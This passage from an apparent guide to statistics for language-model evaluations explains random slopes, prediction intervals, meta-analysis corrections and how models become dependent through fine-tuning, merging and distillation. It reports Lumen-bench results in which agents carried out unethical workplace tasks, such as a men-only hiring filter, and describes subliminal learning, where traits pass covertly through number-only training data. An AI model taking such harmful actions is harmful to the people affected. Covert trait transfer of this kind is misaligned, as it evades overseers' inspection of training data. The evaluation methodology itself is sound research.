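The instruction clearly raises accuracy on average, but it may well harm a new model. If effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation (τ) of 12, the instruction helps about 80% of models and lowers accuracy in the other 20%. The 80% is uncertain because the true average is uncertain. With τ still at 12, it would be 56% if the true average were 1.7 points and 94% if it were 18.3.

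Testing more models narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 1,000 models, the researcher would know the average to within one point, but the prediction interval would still run from about −14 to 34, because models would still differ from one another.

The prediction interval and the 80% figure also depend heavily on the assumption that effects are normally distributed. Suppose half of all models lost 2 points and half gained 22. The average would be 10 and τ would be 12, as in the example, but only half of the models would gain. A plot of the individual effects can reveal a split like this.

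### Partial pooling

The researcher may also want to know the effect in one particular tested model. Its own measured effect is noisy, while the average of all 12 ignores whatever is special about it. Partial pooling combines the two:

$$\tilde{\theta}_m = \lambda_m \hat{\theta}_m + (1 - \lambda_m)\,\hat{\beta}_1, \qquad \lambda_m = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_m^2}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_m$ is the model's measured effect and $s_m$ is the sampling error of that measurement. In the invented example, λ is 144/169, or 0.85, so each model's estimate relies mostly on its own data. A model with a measured effect of −6 points gets an estimate of −3.6. If the researcher had tested it on a quarter as many prompts, its sampling error would be 10 points, λ would be 0.59, and the estimate would be about +0.6. Statisticians use the term *shrinkage* for this movement towards the average.

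An untested model has no data of its own, so its λ is zero and the best estimate for it is the population average of 10 points. The prediction interval describes how far off that estimate could be.

### The same calculation as a meta-analysis

Medical researchers met this problem when they combined trials of one treatment from different hospitals. A random-effects meta-analysis treats each trial's true effect as a draw from a distribution of effects. With models in place of trials, the equation is

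$$\hat{\theta}_m = \mu + u_m + e_m, \qquad u_m \sim N(0, \tau^2), \qquad e_m \sim N(0, s_m^2)$$

The researcher estimates one effect per model and then averages the effects, weighting each by $1/(\tau^2 + s_m^2)$. When every model has the same sampling error, as in the invented example, the weights are equal and the result is the same as that of an ordinary *t*-test on the 12 effects. A researcher with a balanced experiment can therefore get the wide interval without special software.

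The weights matter when some models have much more data than others. Suppose one of the 12 models has a sampling error of 1 point and the other 11 still have errors of 5 points. A common-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect is identical in every model, weights each result by $1/s_m^2$, so the heavily tested model gets 69% of the total weight. It gets about 10% in the random-effects analysis, because measuring one model precisely reveals little about the others.

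The same data can test whether the models share the same true effect. The analyst sums the squared distances of the measured effects from their average and divides by the squared sampling error. If all 12 models had the same true effect, the result would average 11 and exceed 19.7 only 5% of the time. The measured effects have a standard deviation of 13 points, which gives a result of 74.

This kind of meta-analysis assumes that the models' sampling errors are independent, an assumption that fails if all the models answered the same prompts. The full equation with crossed prompt effects can account for shared prompts, so it is the better choice for most benchmark data.

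### Why a random intercept is not enough

Many papers include a random intercept for each model but no random slope. That doesn't extend a treatment effect to other models. The reason is easiest to see in a linear version of the equation, with $e$ for the noise:

$$y_{mi} = \beta_0 + u_{0m} + (\beta_1 + u_{1m})\,x_{mi} + e_{mi}$$

To find the effect in model *m*, subtract its average score without the treatment from its average score with it:

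$$\bar{y}_{m1} - \bar{y}_{m0} = \beta_1 + u_{1m} + (\bar{e}_{m1} - \bar{e}_{m0})$$

The random intercept $u_{0m}$ is in both averages and cancels out. The random slope remains. Over *M* models, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\beta}_1) = \frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{M}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance from the noise in one model's measured effect. An analysis without a random slope in effect sets τ to zero. In the invented example, it would give a standard error of about 1.44, the same as the analysis with the models fixed, although the paper could truthfully report that it treated models as random. The random intercept does widen the margin of error for the models' average accuracy, which is a different claim.

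In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six models could tell words that came from the user from words the models had made up. In the first experiment, a model either repeated the second word of a pair or made one up to go with the first word, then had to identify where the second word came from. The model did the whole task in a single reply in one condition and over several turns of a conversation in the other, called Trial-Chain.

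Trial-Chain reduced the odds that a model would fail to repeat a word from the prompt by a factor of about six (coefficient −1.80 logits, standard error 0.16). Ranjan and colleagues first treated the six models as fixed effects. As a more conservative check, they then replaced the fixed terms with a random intercept for each model. The coefficient was −1.80 both times, as one would expect if the intercepts cancel.

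The check also gave an intraclass correlation of .361, the share of variance that lies between models (1.86 out of 5.15 on the logit scale). This figure measures how much the models differ in their general tendency to fail, not how much the effect of Trial-Chain differs between them.

That effect differed between models. The failure rate fell in five of the six, including from 63.2% to 10.4% in Gemma 3 12B, but rose from 0% to 14.6% in Gemma 3 27B. A sign test, which treats each model as one observation and counts only the direction of the change, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.22. The random-intercept analysis gives a *z* of −10.9, far beyond any usual significance threshold. The sign test is weak because it ignores the size of the changes, but most of the difference between the two results is because the random-intercept analysis counts 1,728 trials instead of six models.

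Ranjan and colleagues rightly limit their conclusions to the six models they tested. They cite the large variance between models and the small number of models. The small number is a sound reason, but the variance is less relevant to the effect of Trial-Chain, because a small intraclass correlation wouldn't have justified a general claim either.

Ranjan and colleagues' second experiment has the same difficulty, but with sessions as the unit. They ran 4,800 simulated sessions, treated each as a participant and gave each a random intercept. That supports conclusions about further sessions with the same six models. Corrective feedback helped Llama 3.3 70B tell the two kinds of words apart in the shorter sessions, but it led Gemma 3 12B to give systematically reversed answers, so the average effect of feedback is a poor predictor of its effect on a seventh model.

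A low intraclass correlation does not show that a result applies widely, because models with the same average score can still react very differently to a treatment. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, tested 12 models from five providers and found that only 2.6% of the variance lay between models. The paper makes no claim about model families it did not test. As a check, it also reports standard errors clustered by model, which can account for differences in the effect between models without estimating a slope for each one.

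### An analysis with random slopes

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages and tried to explain why scores differ between languages. One possible cause is tokenizer fertility, which is the average number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model's tokenizer produces per word. Fertility depends on both the model and the language. The researchers' conclusion changed when they let the effect of fertility vary between models. They did not assign fertility as a treatment, but the statistical issue is the same.

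On reasoning benchmarks, the average effect of fertility was close to zero, and its 90% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) just included zero. But the effect varied between models, and the random slope had a standard deviation of 5.8 accuracy points for each standard deviation of fertility. The random slope accounted for 12.1% of the variance in reasoning scores, compared with 1.4% on benchmarks of understanding. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that averaging across models hid a real effect.

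Their main finding concerns how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with a reasoning score 9.4 points higher (90% interval 7.4 to 11.6). But the equation has no random slope for similarity, so the interval does not account for the association being stronger in some models than in others.

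Uppadhyay and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the other predictors are properties of the language alone, whereas they measured this one separately in each model. But even a property of the language can matter more to some models than to others. For example, a shortage of text in a language may do less harm to a model whose developer collected extra text in it. Uppadhyay and colleagues also report that adding more slopes did not improve predictions for a language left out of the analysis, but they would have had to leave out a model to learn whether a result extends to another model.

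The study also shows that differences between models can depend on the benchmark. For reasoning, differences specific to a pairing of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3% of the variance, while general differences between models accounted for 12.7%. A result from one reasoning benchmark may therefore not hold on another, even for the same models. Uppadhyay and colleagues caution that with only seven models, the statistical assumptions can pull the estimated slopes strongly towards their average.

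### Estimating the spread between models

All these intervals depend on τ, which the researcher has to estimate. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates τ as the value that makes the data most probable, but it treats the estimated average as if it were the true one. The measured effects always lie closer to their own average than to the true average, so this estimate of τ tends to be too small.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects the problem by using only the differences among the effects, which do not depend on the average. In the invented example, REML gives $\sqrt{13^2 - 5^2} = 12$ points. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives 11.4, because it divides the squared differences by 12 instead of 11. The correction matters more when there are fewer models. REML applies to the linear version of the analysis, and common software fits logit equations by an approximate form of ordinary maximum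 likelihood.

Software often fails to estimate random slopes from only a few models. It may report a singular fit, which means that an estimated variance is zero or the random effects are perfectly correlated. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried two equations with separate coefficients for each model. Both gave singular fits, so the paper reports the version with a random intercept for each model.

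*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) began with all the random effects its design allowed and removed random slopes until the fit converged, which left only random intercepts. This is a problem for one of the paper's two main predictors, the difference between languages, because each model is tested on many pairs of languages. It is less of a problem for the other predictor, model size, which is constant within each model. The random intercept therefore does not cancel out of the estimated effect of size, and the analysis accounts for differences between models.

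A singular fit usually means that the data contain too little information to separate τ from noise, which is common when few models are tested. It doesn't prove that τ is zero. A researcher can then calculate one effect per model and analyse those effects directly, or use Bayesian methods.

### Bayesian estimation with HiBayES

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses which values of τ are plausible before the data come in. It then updates that distribution with the data and returns a range of values for τ instead of a single estimate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. HiBayES writes each random effect as an average plus a standard deviation multiplied by a standard normal draw. For the effect of the instruction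 in model *m*, this could be

$$\gamma_m = \mu_\gamma + \tau z_m, \qquad z_m \sim N(0,1), \qquad \mu_\gamma \sim N(0,1), \qquad \tau \sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.5)$$

where a half-normal distribution is the part of a bell curve above zero.

The researcher first simulates data from the priors to check that they are sensible. A program then draws thousands of sets of parameter values, most often drawing those that best fit the data and the priors. By default, HiBayES runs four sequences of draws, discarding the first 2,000 draws in each and keeping the next 2,000 to 4,000. If the four sequences give conflicting results, those results aren't ready to use.

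To predict an untested model, the researcher then draws a new *z* for each kept pair of $\mu_\gamma$ and τ and calculates $\mu_\gamma + \tau z$. The middle 95% of the results is the prediction interval. It accounts for the uncertainty about τ, which the formula in the invented example handles only roughly.

Luettgau and colleagues use their examples to answer narrower questions. In the first, they estimate how well one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performs across two kinds of task. It scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES instead places overall performance midway between the two scores. Models tested on unequal numbers of prompts need similar treatment.

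The third example comes closer to a treatment effect. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, and asked whether more reasoning effort improved the results. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. The other two models ran at a single level of effort, so the evidence comes from only two models, both from OpenAI. The published equation also gives each model's reasoning effect its own average, with none shared across models, so it can describe the effect in the tested models but can't predict it in another one.

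The prior on τ also has to be chosen carefully. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits for the spread of model abilities in their second example and the spread of reasoning effects in their third. At accuracies near 50%, that prior puts a 95% probability on a spread of less than 5 percentage points. In the invented example, τ is 12 points, or about 0.48 logits, which is almost impossible under this prior. A researcher who copied it could get a prediction interval that is much too narrow. Rerunning the analysis with a wider prior shows how much the result depends on the choice.

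The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement lists reliable evaluation with smaller datasets as a benefit. Partial pooling does reduce the number of prompts each model needs, since every model's estimate also uses data from the others. But it can't make up for testing too few models, because a small sample of models leaves the spread between models uncertain.

### When fixed effects are the right choice

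A hospital choosing between two named products needs to know how they differ on the kind of questions its staff will ask. It doesn't need to know how other models behave, so the analysis should treat the products as fixed effects and the questions as random effects.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) follows this design. It compares search systems built on language models across 30 datasets to find which performed best over a wide range of material. The analysis treats the systems as fixed and the datasets as random, so its estimates extend to other datasets but not to other systems. This suits a reader choosing among the tested systems.

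Shrinkage can still be useful when the models are fixed in this sense. In the invented example, the largest of the 12 measured effects would typically be about 31 points, but the true effect in that model would average about 28, because a model usually ranks first partly through luck. Someone who picks the best performer from a long list should therefore expect slightly less than its measured result, even if they care about no other model.

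This overlap is one reason statisticians disagree about the words "fixed" and "random". *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) lists five definitions. In one, effects are random if they vary between individuals. In another, they are random if the researcher is interested in the underlying population, and fixed if the effects are interesting in themselves. In a third, they are random if the analyst estimates them with shrinkage. The effects in the 12 invented models vary, so they are random by the first definition. For a buyer who cares only about those 12 products, they are fixed by the second definition, but random by the third if the buyer uses shrinkage.

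Gelman's *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* repeats that "random effect" has no clear definition. He prefers to call effects constant or varying and to treat the scope of the conclusion as a separate matter. A study of language models would therefore let the treatment effect vary between models, then state whether its conclusion is about the tested models or a larger population. Including a random term in the equation does not by itself make every result general.

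One published *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* doubted that avoiding the terms "fixed" and "random" is always wise, because choosing between them forces researchers to think about how they designed the study. Another *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* pointed out that researchers often want to draw conclusions beyond a population even when they have data on all of it. For example, economists with data on all 50 US states may treat the states as part of a larger hypothetical population. Similarly, a researcher who has tested every model in a catalogue still needs τ to make a claim about future models.

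A third *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* objected that Gelman treats the effects in a group as exchangeable without comment. If small and large models are not exchangeable, a researcher can answer the objection by adding size to the equation:

$$\theta_m = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\text{size}_m + u_{1m}$$

Now τ measures only the differences that size doesn't explain. If size explained half of the variance between the 12 invented models, τ would fall from 12 to about 8.5 points. The prediction interval for a new model of average size would then run from about −10 to 30 points.

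## What can be concluded from a handful of models?

With enough prompts, a study of six models can measure each of them precisely. Its estimate of τ, the between-model standard deviation, still comes from only six numbers. Suppose the models are independent draws from a population in which effects follow a normal distribution, and the sampling error is small enough to ignore. With *n* models and an estimate $\hat\tau$, the 95% confidence interval is

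$$\hat{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; \hat{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ terms are the values that a chi-squared variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom falls below 97.5% and 2.5% of the time. For six models, the interval runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate.

Suppose six models had produced the same estimates as the 12 invented ones, an average effect of 10 points and a τ of 12. The true τ could then be as low as 7.5 points or as high as 29. If the true average is 10, the instruction lowers accuracy in 9% of models when τ is 7.5 and in 37% when τ is 29.

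### When all the models agree

A sign test avoids estimating τ by counting only the direction of each effect. If a treatment is equally likely to raise or lower a model's score, the chance that all *n* models move in the same direction is $2 \times (1/2)^n$. That is 0.0625 for five models and 0.031 for six. A two-sided sign test with fewer than six models therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the effects are. With six models, a single exception, as in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, raises the *p*-value to 0.22. With one exception, the *p*-value is below 0.05 only if there are at least nine models.

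Unanimous results are also weaker evidence of a universal behaviour than they look. If a share *q* of the population lacks the behaviour, the chance that *n* independently drawn models all show it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the 16 models in Agent-SafetyBench, an earlier test of AI agents, scored above 60% for safety. Even if those 16 were independent random draws, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 17% of the population would score above 60%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 models, none of them scoring above 60%. The conclusion would be even weaker if the models were related.

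| Models tested | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of the estimate | Lowest possible sign-test *p* (two-sided) | Possible share of exceptions when all tested models agree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.063 | 45% |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 0.031 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.002 | 26% |
| 16 | 0.74 to 1.55 | 0.00003 | 17% |

### Intervals for the average effect

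The average effect is easier to estimate than τ. An ordinary 95% *t* interval on the per-model effects accounts for a poorly estimated spread by using a larger multiplier, 2.57 for six models. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval would contain the true average only 89% of the time.

The Hartung-Knapp adjustment extends the *t* interval to models measured with unequal precision. It weights each model by $w_m = 1/(\hat\tau^2 + s_m^2)$, as in a random-effects meta-analysis, and then rescales the standard error by how widely the measured effects actually spread:

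$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{q}{\sum_m w_m}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_m w_m\left(\hat{\theta}_m - \hat{\mu}\right)^2$$

Here *q* is the scaling factor, not the share of exceptions.

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses in each of many scenarios and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true average. Their units were medical studies rather than models. The table shows the results when all units are equally precise and the variance between units is ten times the sampling variance. (In the invented example it is about six times.)

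| Method | 3 units | 5 units | 7 units | 10 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal interval (multiplier 1.96) | 82.1% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| Hartung-Knapp | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Kenward-Roger | 98.0% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

Hartung-Knapp did worse when the units differed greatly in precision. With five units of mixed sizes, its coverage fell to 90.8%. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by giving every language model the same number of prompts.

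The adjustment can also make an interval narrower. If the measured effects happen to lie unusually close together, *q* falls below 1 and the standard error shrinks. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) examines a version that never lets *q* fall below 1. This version is safer, but its intervals are sometimes wider than necessary. *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) accepts the adjustment as a possible replacement for the standard method but advises researchers to report the standard results as well, as a check.

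Prediction intervals are less reliable. In Partlett and Riley's simulations, they worked well when there were at least five equally precise units with large differences between them. When the variance between units equalled the sampling variance, the conventional 95% prediction interval from ten units contained the next unit's effect 88.3% of the time.

All these simulations drew the effects from a normal distribution. Suppose instead that an instruction does nothing in 90% of models and adds 50 points in the other 10%, so its average effect is 5 points. A sample of six models has a 53% chance of containing none that respond. In that case, the researcher would usually report a narrow interval around zero that excludes the true average.

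More prompts per model would not be enough to justify a *t* test across the six models. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data, describes a theorem that justifies *t* tests on separate group estimates when each group is large, but it notes that the theorem's assumptions fail if members of a group share even a simple random effect. If responses from the same model share such an effect, the *t* test requires the effects in different models to be close to normal, and six models are too few to check that.

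### Corrections inside a mixed-effects analysis

Researchers who fit all the responses in one mixed-effects regression face the same problem in a less visible form. The software divides the estimated effect by its standard error and may compare the result with a normal distribution, as if thousands of responses had made the standard error precise. The Satterthwaite correction uses a *t* distribution instead and works out its degrees of freedom from how uncertain the estimated variance *V* is:

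$$\nu = \frac{2V^2}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}$$

In a balanced study of 12 models with random slopes, this gives 11 degrees of freedom. The Kenward-Roger correction also increases the standard error. Neither makes up for a missing random slope, because with only a random intercept for each model, the formula gives degrees of freedom close to the number of responses.

Most of the simulation evidence concerns medical trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as everyone at a hospital, to a treatment. In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, uncorrected mixed-effects analyses of six groups gave false positives about 8.5% of the time instead of 5%. Generalized estimating equations, which rely on cluster-robust standard errors, gave false positives 18.5% of the time.

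The corrections reduce false positives but can also make real effects harder to detect. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* found no method that kept the error rate at its intended level in every design. Satterthwaite produced fewer false positives than intended when there were few groups, small groups or little correlation within groups. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* simulated trials in which groups start treatment at different times. With four groups, both corrections improved coverage but did not restore it to 95%. In one version of the analysis with ten or fewer groups, Kenward-Roger almost never gave a false positive, which also made it poor at finding real effects.

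### The wild cluster bootstrap

A researcher can also build the comparison distribution from the data, using the wild cluster bootstrap. The researcher first fits the regression as if the treatment had no effect, then creates thousands of artificial data sets by randomly choosing, for each model, whether to keep or reverse the signs of all its residuals. Refitting the regression to each data set shows how large the *t* statistic can be when the treatment has no effect.

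With six models there are 64 ways to choose the signs. Two of them give the original *t* statistic or its negative, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 2/64, or 0.031, the same limit as for the sign test. In the "check your answer" example with six models, all the gains were positive, so the bootstrap gives exactly 0.031, while the *t* test gives 0.025.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends using the method almost all the time because it often works much better than conventional clustered standard errors. It also warns that no number of groups guarantees reliable conventional errors, which can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones.

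The choice of method can matter near the significance threshold. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on 20 prompts, treating each prompt as a cluster, and described 20 as the low end of the number of clusters needed for clustered standard errors. The conventional test gave a *p*-value of 0.050, and a bootstrap that resampled whole prompts gave 0.062. Because the clusters were prompts, neither *p*-value supports conclusions about other models.

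Comparisons between kinds of model are especially unreliable. If a study has one closed model and eleven open ones, a conventional clustered standard error for the difference can be too small by a factor of five or more, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference*. The cluster jackknife, which leaves out one group at a time, gives better standard errors. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found them much more reliable than the conventional ones in simulated policy studies, but the jackknife could still produce far too many false positives when only a few groups received the treatment. Experiments that run every model with and without an instruction avoid this problem, because each model serves as its own comparison.

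### Priors on τ

With few models, a Bayesian analysis has to take much of its information about τ from the prior. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) cites a suggestion to use half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1.0 when effects are log odds ratios, which are in the same units as the logit effects in a mixed-effects analysis.

A prior with a scale of 0.5 gives a 95% probability that τ is below 0.98 logits, or about 24 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. It therefore allows for the 12-point τ in the invented example, which the prior with a scale of 0.1 in HiBayES almost ruled out.

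A reasonable prior can make an analysis possible, but the answer may still be vague. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) applied the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 to four medical studies. Three had effects between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fourth had one of about 2.0. The interval for the average was wide and the prediction interval was very wide, which is appropriate when one unit in four looks so different.

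These scales reflect experience with medical treatments, and prompts may affect language models more or less consistently than drugs affect patients. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) shows how to estimate a prior for τ from a collection of earlier meta-analyses. Researchers could do the same for language models if enough studies reported the effect in every model tested. Until then, researchers can report results under both suggested scales.

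### Reporting each model separately

Researchers can also report each model's effect with its own margin of error and make no claim about other models. This requires no estimate of τ and no assumption about how the models were chosen. For three or four models, it is usually the most informative option.

*IatroBench* (2026) took this approach to omission harm, the harm from what a model leaves out of its answers to clinical questions. The six models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28. In separate tests, all six had a median above 0.5 (*p* < 0.0001 for each). In the preregistered scenario-level analysis, which excluded empty answers, five models passed and GPT-5.2 did not (*p* = 0.08).

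The separate tests show which model's result depends on the method, which a pooled average would hide. The very small *p*-values are evidence about how these six models would perform on further questions. Even if all six truly exceed the threshold, up to 39% of the population of models might not.

### Lumen-bench and its 27 models

Bonás and colleagues' own benchmark is a larger study with the same difficulty. They gave 30 models access to software tools and asked them to do unethical things at work, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. They presented each of 108 scenarios in five languages, both as a plain request and with each of five kinds of social pressure added. They ran all of these versions under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before a request), an ethical one that told the model to refuse unethical requests and a neutral one that did not. This gave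 6,480 trials per model and 194,400 in all. Models took a harmful action in 2.76% of trials under the ethical prompt and 13.64% under the neutral one.

In a logistic regression with a separate fixed term for each model, the odds ratio was 11.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.54 to 20.10. The regression used 174,928 observations, but Bonás and colleagues clustered the standard errors by model, so the interval is based on 27 clusters, and they describe it as approximate. Using a multiplier from a *t* distribution with 26 degrees of freedom instead of the normal one would widen the interval only to about 6.4 to 20.7.

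The uneven distribution of harmful actions is a bigger concern. Five models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3, account for about 70% of them. Models that rarely act harmfully add little information about the odds ratio, so the estimate depends heavily on a few clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that standard errors can be far too small in that situation, and that very little is known about how clustered errors behave in logistic regressions with few groups.

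Bonás and colleagues dropped three of the 30 models, leaving 27 clusters, because Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in any trial. The regression has no finite baseline estimate for such a model, since a lower baseline always fits better, a problem called separation.

If a model took no harmful actions under either prompt, its results are compatible with any odds ratio, as long as its underlying rate of harmful actions is low enough. We therefore can't conclude that its odds ratio is 1. If the odds ratio were the same in every model, dropping these three models would lose almost no information about it. If it varies, the odds ratio of 11.47 describes only models that took at least one harmful action in the study, which means they were selected by the outcome the study was measuring.

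The exclusion also changes which kinds of model the result represents. The three excluded models are a third of the nine closed models and half of the six in the most expensive tier, and they include the only model from Anthropic. The odds ratio may therefore be a poor guide for someone choosing among expensive closed models. The difference in percentage points can be calculated for all 30 models. It is 10.9 points, and would be about 12.1 without the three.

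Two numbers would describe the population better than one: the share of models that take at least one harmful action, and the odds ratio among those models. Of the 30 models, 27 took at least one harmful action. If the 30 were independent random draws, the population share would be between 73% and 98%. A mixed-effects regression could include all 30 models, but its estimates for the three that took no harmful action would depend heavily on the assumption that baselines follow a normal distribution.

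Even those three models could pose some risk, although they took no harmful actions in their 6,480 trials. The trials are variations on 108 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could lead to a harmful action under the conditions tested.

To compare languages, Bonás and colleagues counted each model once. Under the ethical prompt, harmful actions were more common in Hindi than in English in 14 models, less common in 4 and equally common in 12 (adjusted *p* = 0.006). Under the neutral prompt, the adjusted *p*-value for Hindi ranged from 0.016 to 0.061 depending on which model they left out, so statistical significance could depend on a single model.

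Splitting the models by price left only six to nine in each tier. For the seven models in the second-cheapest tier, a supplementary meta-analysis estimated an odds ratio of 2.32 for Hindi against English, with an interval from 1.84 to 2.92. It used the DerSimonian-Laird method, and *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns that this method can give deceptively narrow intervals with fewer than about ten units. Here the method estimated that the effect did not vary between models, but seven models are too few to establish that. The test that treated each model as one observation gave a *p*-value of 0.040, or 0.370 after correction for multiple comparisons. Bonás and colleagues relied on that test and called the differences between tiers descriptive.

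## How do language models come to depend on one another?

The calculations for small samples assume that the tested models are independent draws from a population. Many studies violate that assumption. In Lumen-bench, for example, three of the five models that took most of the harmful actions came from the Qwen3 family. If those three behave alike because they share something, such as training data, we learn less about other models from them than we would from three unrelated ones.

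Two models are dependent if a researcher who knows the population average can predict the effect in one model better by also knowing the effect in the other. Their random slopes in the mixed-effects equation then have a nonzero covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(u_{1m}, u_{1m'})$. Models can become dependent because developers copy weights, train on text generated by other models, use the same public data or use the same tests to choose models.

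### Fine-tuning from a common base model

A fine-tuned model starts from a base model's trained weights, so it inherits what the base model learned, except what the extra training changes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived only if its developer started from another model's weights. Using the same architecture or code does not count, which makes sense because a model with randomly initialized weights has not learned anything.

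One base model can have many descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study that uses lineage to predict performance, included 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family. Anyone testing all 143 would be testing weights that mostly go back to a single pretraining run.

Some descendants are little more than copies. Quantization stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so it can run on cheaper hardware. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes an IBM base model with 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) found that quantized versions of larger models match their originals more closely. Counting a large model and its quantized copy separately is therefore close to counting the same model twice.

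### Sizes and versions from one developer

Models of different sizes cannot start from identical weights, because their layers have different dimensions. They usually share training text and methods instead. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia models of every size on the same text in the same order.

Successive versions can also be linked through their training data. According to its 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to extract text from documents and to write mathematical and programming examples for Qwen3's training. It also trained the smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones. A study that tests three sizes of Qwen3 could therefore include one model and two others trained on its outputs.

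Even a developer's own labels can be wrong. Some models in EleutherAI's PolyPythia collection were supposed to have different random starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that they did not, and trained two new models as replacements.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models, often without any further training. The simplest merge of two models is a weighted average,

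$$W = aW_1 + (1-a)W_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the parents' weights and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The merged model inherits from both parents.

*MERGE³* (2025), which presents a way to search for good merges using less compute, explains that merging works only when the parent models are all fine-tuned from the same base model. Its experiments used 27 descendants of Mistral-7B. A merged model's parents are therefore usually related already, and merging adds a second, closer connection between them and the merged model.

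### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student may train on text the teacher wrote (hard labels) or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token (soft labels). Tang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 as an example of small models being trained on soft labels from larger ones.

A distilled model can inherit from two unrelated models, its base model and its teacher. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own model, R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B therefore have different base models but the same teacher. A researcher who records only the base model would treat the two as unrelated.

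DeepSeek disclosed this distillation, but other cases are in dispute. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI did not give details of the evidence, so this remains an accusation. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions another allegation, that certain proprietary models derive from open ones such as Qwen2.5-14B, and notes that such claims are often hard to check from a model's published description.

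### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
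2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask this student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

A student model often names its teacher's favourite animal, even when it was trained only on numbers the teacher generated. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed only between models with the same base model, and not, for example, between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

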